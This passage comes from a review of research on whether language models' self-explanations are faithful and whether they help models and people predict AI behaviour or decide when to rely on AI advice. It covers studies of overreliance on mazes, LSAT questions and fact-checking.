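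Both models then did much better on new conversations, including simulated ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, which the training data didn't cover. They also improved on planted hints, which the training did not target. In one test, users asked for a moral judgement and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it said so in 82 percent of the cases where this was true and 9 percent of those where it wasn't. Even after training, Qwen3.5-397B said so in only 11 percent of the cases where it was true and in none where it wasn't. On new conversations, both models came close to, but did not clearly beat, Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same text as an outsider.

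Training the models to explain themselves worked less well. Each model was trained to say why it had behaved as it did, using answers that listed the causes and the experiments supporting them. The large model became better at naming a hint when it had mattered and omitting it when it hadn't, with accuracy rising from 59 to 68 percent. The small model mainly learned to name the hint whether or not it had mattered. On the moral questions, it named the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82 percent of those where it hadn't. A test that checked only whether explanations mention influential hints would have shown a large improvement.

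On new conversations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Explaining is probably harder than predicting because the yes-or-no question already supplies a possible cause, while to explain a decision the model has to find one among everything in the conversation. A builder may therefore get more reliable answers by asking a trained model about particular changes than by asking it why it made a decision.

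### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

Mayne and colleagues found that, overall, a model's own explanations helped predictors slightly more than another model's did. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short tenure, while Sonnet's stressed her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. When the models were then given an employee with a higher degree and longer tenure, GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Sonnet did not. All five predictors were right about a model's second prediction when they had its own explanation, and wrong when they had the other model's.

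The Gemma 3 models also showed this advantage. They don't write hidden reasoning before answering, so the advantage can't come only from rereading such reasoning. Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of introspection.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for the same advantage by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen's behaviour, and then both on identical data about Llama's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

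The two results can both be right. The outside models in the first study knew almost nothing about the model they were explaining. That model would have had an advantage over them just by writing down what it generally considers important about employees, without observing how it made the particular decision. In the second study, the outsider had learned the model's habits from about 24,000 examples, and the advantage disappeared. This doesn't rule out introspection. Belinda Li and colleagues did find an advantage on planted hints with the same two models, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that on more varied tasks, models may need more training before any private knowledge shows.

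### People gain more confidence than accuracy

These recent results all come from model predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well. They used the same kind of yes-or-no questions as Chen and colleagues, but measured accuracy with and without the explanation. They generated some follow-up questions with language models and made others by systematically changing the original question, for instance by replacing a key term with a related one or turning "all" into "some".

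The explanations raised the average accuracy of the two models used as predictors, by about 31 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. Some of this gain may have come from the models making predictions more often, since they could also decline to predict if the available information was insufficient.

GPT-4's explanations barely helped the 28 human participants predict its answers. Participants were correct 61.4 percent of the time without the explanations and 63.4 percent with them, a difference of 14 answers in 700 that could be due to chance. But the explanations made them much more confident in their predictions. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though seeing a question a second time may account for some of this increase.

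Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve predictions for people as well as models, which overstates a 2-point gain. The participants' comments are more informative. Participants did well when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered, they had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail made them abandon a correct first guess. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

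The model predictors and the people gave the same answer only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but those annotators only had to decide what an explanation implies. The participants here had to predict what a model would do. Results from model predictors are therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help people.

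### Why the results differ

Both of the large 2026 studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 8.1 points on the tables but didn't raise it on unexpected behaviour in conversations. A difference between models can't explain this gap, although Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering only in the first study. Predictor strength can't fully explain it either, because the untrained explanations in the second study didn't help even the weakest predictors.

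The type of task is a more likely cause, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A table row has about ten named features. Mayne and colleagues asked models to discuss how these had influenced the decision and to list the most important ones. The follow-up changed one or two of the same features, so the predictor needed exactly this kind of list. In a conversation, the decision may depend on a parameter name or a position in a list, which a model is unlikely to offer as a reason.

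The studies also selected their cases differently. Most decisions about patients and employees are ordinary, and the reason a person would expect is often the one the model used. CHIVE keeps only behaviour that seemed unexpected, where the obvious reason is more likely to be wrong. Its results probably understate how good explanations of ordinary answers are, and the results on tables probably overstate how good explanations of failures are. A builder whose users will mostly ask about surprising outputs should test the explainer on those.

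### Do larger models explain more faithfully?

Researchers also disagree about this. The table shows the NSG, in percent, of the smallest and largest models that Mayne and colleagues tested in each family. For the three commercial families, whose model sizes are not public, it shows the least and most capable versions.

| Family | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 11.0 (0.6 billion parameters) | 35.6 (32 billion) |
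| Gemma 3 | 17.5 (1 billion) | 34.9 (27 billion) |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 (nano) | 34.7 (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 26.8 (Haiku) | 28.4 (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 30.8 (Flash) | 28.4 (Pro) |

Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family. But the best Gemma 3 model was the one with 4 billion parameters, which scored 36.5 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the more capable Opus. Mayne and colleagues conclude that very weak models explain themselves badly and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability.

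This would reconcile some of the earlier findings. The 75-model study found that larger models did better, and it included many small ones. Matton and colleagues ranked the oldest model first, but that ranking was uncertain. Parcalabescu and Frank saw no clear trend, but CC-SHAP does not measure whether an explanation helps a predictor.

Even within one study, the trend can depend on what information the baseline predictors are given. An additional test of the Qwen 3 models used baseline predictors that were given neither the model's original answer nor its explanation. In this test, the smallest model showed the largest gain. It almost always chose the same option, so a single answer could greatly help a predictor, however poor the explanation.

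Training may affect the NSG more than model size does. Mayne and colleagues tested versions of the open model Olmo 3 that its developers released from each stage of training. The NSG stayed flat or fell while the model learned from general text, then rose overall during the later training that turned it into an assistant. Extra reasoning before the answer improved the NSG slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not improve it for GPT-5.2.

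## Testing whether explanations help people decide

Someone who can predict what a system will do may still not know when to follow its advice. A doctor might foresee that a program will diagnose pneumonia in a patient without being any better at noticing that the diagnosis is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that asking people to guess a model's predictions can lead to different conclusions about explanations than measuring the decisions people make with the model's help. In a decision study, participants answer questions with an AI system's advice, and researchers count how many of the final answers are right.

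### What a study has to compare

A sound study needs a task with a known answer and at least three groups of people. One group decides alone, another sees the system's prediction, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation. Only a comparison between the last two shows what the explanation adds.

Researchers also need to know how accurate the system is by itself. In one earlier experiment that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, people spotted fake reviews with 51.1 percent accuracy alone and 74.6 percent with a system that explained its advice. The system alone was right 87.0 percent of the time, so people would have done best by always agreeing with it. When a system is this much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their accuracy, whether or not they understand the advice. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people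 and the system were about equally accurate.

Researchers also have to analyze results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure overreliance as the percentage of wrong predictions that people accept. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting a correct prediction.

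Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. The table shows invented results for three groups.

| Group | Right answers where the system is right (of 70) | Right answers where the system is wrong (of 30) | Total right | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 45 | 20 | 65 | – |
| Prediction only | 56 | 18 | 74 | 68 |
| Prediction and explanation | 63 | 11 | 74 | 82 |

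With the explanation, people accept the prediction on 14 more questions, 7 where it is right and 7 where it is wrong, so their accuracy doesn't change. Overreliance rises from 40 percent (12 of 30) to 63 percent (19 of 30). Without the prediction-only group, researchers would attribute a 9-point gain to the explanation, although all of it came from the prediction.

For questions with two possible answers, the change in accuracy is

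a · Δr − (1 − a) · Δw

where a is the proportion of the system's predictions that are right, Δr is the rise in how often people accept right predictions, and Δw is the rise in how often they accept wrong ones. In the example, Δr is 10 points and Δw is 23.3, and the two terms cancel out. If the system were right 90 percent of the time, the same explanation would raise accuracy by 6.7 points. If it were right only half the time, accuracy would fall by 6.7 points. Researchers often choose questions so that errors are common enough to study, and their overall accuracy figures then don't carry over to a system with a different error rate. The separate figures for right and wrong advice are more informative, although people who rarely see an error may also become less watchful.

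Random guessing can also look like overreliance. Someone who picks at random between two options will agree with wrong advice half the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes with four exits partly to lower this figure to 25 percent.

### Explanations that raised acceptance

Bansal and colleagues tested crowd workers on three tasks, with around 100 people in each group. The workers decided whether beer reviews were positive, did the same for book reviews, and answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), in which they chose the best of several responses to a short argument. The comparison group saw the system's prediction and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and up to two sentences written by an expert for the LSAT questions.

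On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the system 84 percent. Together they reached 89 percent without explanations and 88 percent with them. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on book reviews or LSAT questions either. When the system was wrong, explaining the predicted answer lowered accuracy on beer reviews and LSAT questions but improved it on book reviews. Most of the book reviews the system got wrong were easy for people, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed the obvious mistakes and become more careful.

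They also tried presenting the case for a second answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with those predictions less often, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy didn't rise.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied fact-checking with free-text explanations. Eighty crowd workers each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from Wikipedia passages and gave the right verdict on 78 percent of the claims. People who saw only the claims were 59 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for those who saw the passages and 74 percent for those who saw the explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, while reading the passages took about two and a half.

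Splitting the results by whether GPT-3.5 was right shows the cost of this speed. The table gives the participants' accuracy in percent.

| What participants saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| One explanation for each side | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |

In one study, when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. The study had no group that saw only the model's verdict, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the reasons given. Participants might have followed a verdict of "false" just as readily without any reasons.

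Explaining both sides reduced the harm but took away much of the benefit. Compared with a single explanation, it lowered people's accuracy by 14 points when GPT-3.5 was right and raised it by 21 points when GPT-3.5 was wrong. At these rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the system were wrong more than 40 percent of the time. A remedy for overreliance can therefore make decisions worse overall, so a builder needs to know the system's error rate before choosing one.

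### Admission-test questions and visual puzzles

More recent models produced a much better result on LSAT questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave ten difficult questions to 80 university students in four groups of 20. ChatGPT-5 provided the predictions and the language-model explanations, and the researchers selected questions so that it was right on six and wrong on four. The recovery rate in the table is the percentage of wrong predictions that participants replaced with the right answer.

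| What participants saw | Accuracy (%) | Right predictions accepted (%) | Recovery rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Prediction and language-model explanation | 72.5 | 89.2 | 47.5 |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 55.5 | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| Prediction and probability of each answer | 47.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

People who saw the language-model explanations scored 24 points higher than people who saw only the predictions. Of that gain, 16 points came from accepting more right predictions and 8 from replacing more wrong ones. The group that saw only predictions would have scored 60 percent by accepting all of them, which means much of the gain came from correcting underreliance. Even with the explanations, people left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

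The study doesn't show how the students would have done without help, because all four groups saw predictions. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, so one is probably a copying error. A 24-point difference in accuracy is still unlikely to be due to chance with 20 people per group.

The content of the explanations may account for much of their success. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on how each answer option related to the question. A reader could use this text to compare the options and solve the problem, whether or not the text was faithful. The expert explanations came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, who had written an argument for each wrong option. When the prediction was wrong, participants in the expert group presumably read an argument for the wrong answer.

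Cohen and colleagues got a different result on RAVEN puzzles, in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. A group of 20 students who worked without help were right 24.6 percent of the time. Four other groups of 20 saw predictions and scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. Adding verbal explanations, heatmaps of important regions or probabilities did not significantly improve on the prediction alone. The recovery rate was lowest with verbal explanations (16.2 percent) and highest with probabilities (37.5 percent), but the differences among groups fell just short of statistical significance.

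These groups are also hard to compare. The group with verbal explanations received predictions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the groups with heatmaps and probabilities received predictions from a network trained on the puzzles. The researchers also chose each group's ten puzzles separately, so one set may have been easier than another.

In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the prediction, and after seeing an explanation. Comparing each student's own answers removes differences between groups. Accuracy rose from 37.0 percent alone to 49.8 percent with the prediction, and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy was 33.7 percent both before and after the explanation.

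A simple rule did better than any of the displays. The rule was to accept the system's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise to keep the participant's answer. Applied to the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities, it would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. This suggests that deciding when to ask a person can matter as much as deciding what to show them, though the rule still needs to be tested with new participants.

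### Predictions that a reader cannot verify

The right answer to an LSAT question follows from the text, but many real decisions depend on predictions about people that the available facts don't settle. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested 320 people on two such tasks. Participants used a table of about a dozen facts to judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. The AI predictions came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and were right roughly 67 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

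On each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or a style that the prompt described as "propaganda and logical fallacies". Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the system significantly more often when given neutral explanations than when given the prediction alone, and persuasive explanations showed weaker evidence of the same effect. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness, but the propaganda style was less effective, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

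When Marusich and colleagues separated right from wrong predictions, explanations seemed to increase acceptance of wrong ones at least as much as of right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rise in reliance. The flat accuracy doesn't prove this pattern either. If a system is right 70 percent of the time, and an explanation makes people accept both right and wrong predictions 5 points more often, accuracy rises by only 2 points. With 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed such a small gain.

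One example shows why the explanations would be hard to use well. It explained a prediction of high income for a 28-year-old manager who worked 28 hours a week. It listed her degree, job and capital gains as favourable, and suggested that the short hours could mean a high hourly wage. A reader can confirm that every fact is in the table, but can't tell from the explanation whether the short hours should have counted against the prediction. The same facts could also have been used to explain a prediction of low income.

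Every group in the study received predictions. In two earlier studies by some of the same researchers, people did substantially better with predictions than alone. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which adding explanations based on features or rules often brought no further improvement, so their result extends an older pattern to free-text explanations.

### Access to the evidence

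An explanation of a fact-checking verdict can refer to documents that the reader can check. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people evaluated an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the system got wrong. One group saw explanations of the verdict, and another saw explanations, generated with CLUE, of why the system was uncertain. The control group saw only the verdict and the degree of certainty. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page.

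The table shows how often people used the system's prediction, and what proportion of each group opened every document.

| Group | Used right predictions (%) | Used wrong predictions (%) | Opened every document (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 | 57 |
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 | 55 |
| No explanation | 72.8 | 35.5 | 83 |

The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the predictions, whether those were right or wrong, but it did affect how much people read. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking, though all but three of the 208 people opened at least some of the evidence.

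Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence helps prevent the overreliance seen in other studies. Their study can't establish this, because every participant had access to the evidence. Si and colleagues did compare explanations with and without passages. When the explanation was wrong, people who had both were right 43 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone. However, they had to search ten paragraphs for the relevant facts, while participants in the newer study had two documents and explanations that quoted from them.

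The two studies also asked for different decisions. Warren and colleagues first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, but in trial sessions people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the system. The researchers then changed the choice to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research", which measures willingness to use the system but has no simple right answer. For example, one claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system correctly labelled it false, but with only 31 percent certainty. Choosing more research here was careful, but the researchers counted it as not using correct advice.

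Explanations of uncertainty didn't help people more than explanations of the verdict. For a claim about windmills, the explanation of the verdict quoted a passage saying that within three years a turbine on a good site can generate as much energy as was used to build it. The explanation of uncertainty listed phrases that resembled or contradicted the claim and stated whether each raised or lowered the certainty. Some participants found such texts confusing because of the wording, so a clearer account of the same conflicts could still help.

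Most chatbots link to their sources instead of showing the documents on the same page. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such links with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though they increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did.

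This is the better pattern, but it may not have come from people reading the sources. Warren and colleagues point out that participants clicked on a link only 22 to 28 percent of the time, and that Kim and colleagues had chosen sources with correct information. In ordinary use, chatbots sometimes cite pages that are inaccurate or don't support the answer, and people who rarely click would not notice.

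When Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, people accepted wrong answers less often than when the explanations were consistent or absent. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory, and the contradictions arose naturally instead of being inserted, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### When checking is worth the effort

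Vasconcelos and colleagues see overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to lose by accepting it. In a simple form of this account, someone will check an explanation if

c < s and c < e · d · b

Here c is the effort of checking, s is the effort of solving the problem without help, and b is the value of a right answer, all in the same units. The chance that the advice is wrong is e, and the chance that a check will reveal an error is d. This assumes that someone who finds an error can easily get the right answer. If the advice is wrong one time in four and a check always reveals the error, it is worth spending up to 12.5 cents of effort to check an answer worth 50 cents, but only a quarter of a cent to check an answer worth one cent.

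The researchers tested this account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 percent. As an explanation, some participants saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI's answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path made no notable difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily on their own. On the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance and, in an additional analysis, also raised accuracy. The account predicts this, because following a line is far easier than searching a large maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

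Other participants got the path as a list of words, such as "left, up, right, up". The list contained the same information but took effort to follow, and these participants accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the prediction. A third display coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who used it accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people did.

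The account fits most of the results on free text too. An LSAT explanation is about sentences the reader can see, so its mistakes are fairly easy to spot. To check a verbal explanation of a RAVEN puzzle, the reader has to translate words into shapes, much as with the written maze path. Explanations of predicted grades and incomes are easy to read, but checking them reveals little about whether the prediction is right, so d is close to zero.

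In fact-checking, whether people detect a wrong explanation depends on the kind of error it contains. One elaborately worded claim in the study by Si and colleagues was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false but then confirmed both facts. Participants who overruled wrong explanations most often cited a contradiction of this kind. For another claim, GPT-3.5 wrote that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, when he ranked fifth. The explanation contains no sign of this error, so a reader needs the source to find it.

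This account doesn't explain the results of Bansal and colleagues, however. Their LSAT questions were equally open to checking, yet explaining the predicted answer made people's decisions worse when the system was wrong. Perhaps flaws are harder to spot in a text that argues for one option than in a text that discusses every option. The maze experiments are also the only ones here that changed how hard checking was while keeping the task and the advice the same. Every wrong explanation in them had a visible flaw, which no language model guarantees. For free text, the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differ in their models, questions and participants.

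The same reasoning suggests that overreliance may get worse as systems improve. If advice worth 50 cents is wrong one time in a hundred, checking it saves at most half a cent on average, so few people will bother. Skipping the check may be sensible for trivia but is dangerous where a single error can do serious harm. A builder can make checking easier by quoting the relevant passage next to each claim. In domains such as chess, where a program can test individual claims, the builder could also mark the ones that fail, much like the blue section of the path.

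### Satisfaction and trust

Participants usually like explanations, and researchers often report ratings of confidence, trust or usefulness alongside accuracy. Ratings and accuracy can change independently. When students saw an explanation of a RAVEN puzzle after the prediction, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale while their accuracy stayed flat. In the larger RAVEN study, verbal explanations averaged 4.10 out of 5 for understanding, but readers recovered from only 16.2 percent of the errors. On the LSAT questions, the explanations with the highest ratings were also the most helpful, though the ratings alone could not have shown this.

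Kim and colleagues found that explanations and sources each made people more confident in their answers, more satisfied with the justification, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Some of the unasked questions would have been unnecessary, but others might have exposed an error.

In the study by Warren and colleagues, people rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the verdict alone, but they used the predictions the same way with or without an explanation. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. These correlations are small, and they don't show whether trust made people skip the evidence or the evidence lowered their trust.

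The ratings of Frogger rationales also measure confidence, not decisions. A builder who chooses the design users say they prefer may even choose the wrong one. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that forced people to think before they could rely on the system, for instance by making them wait for its explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these interfaces reduced overreliance but also made people accept fewer correct predictions, and participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.
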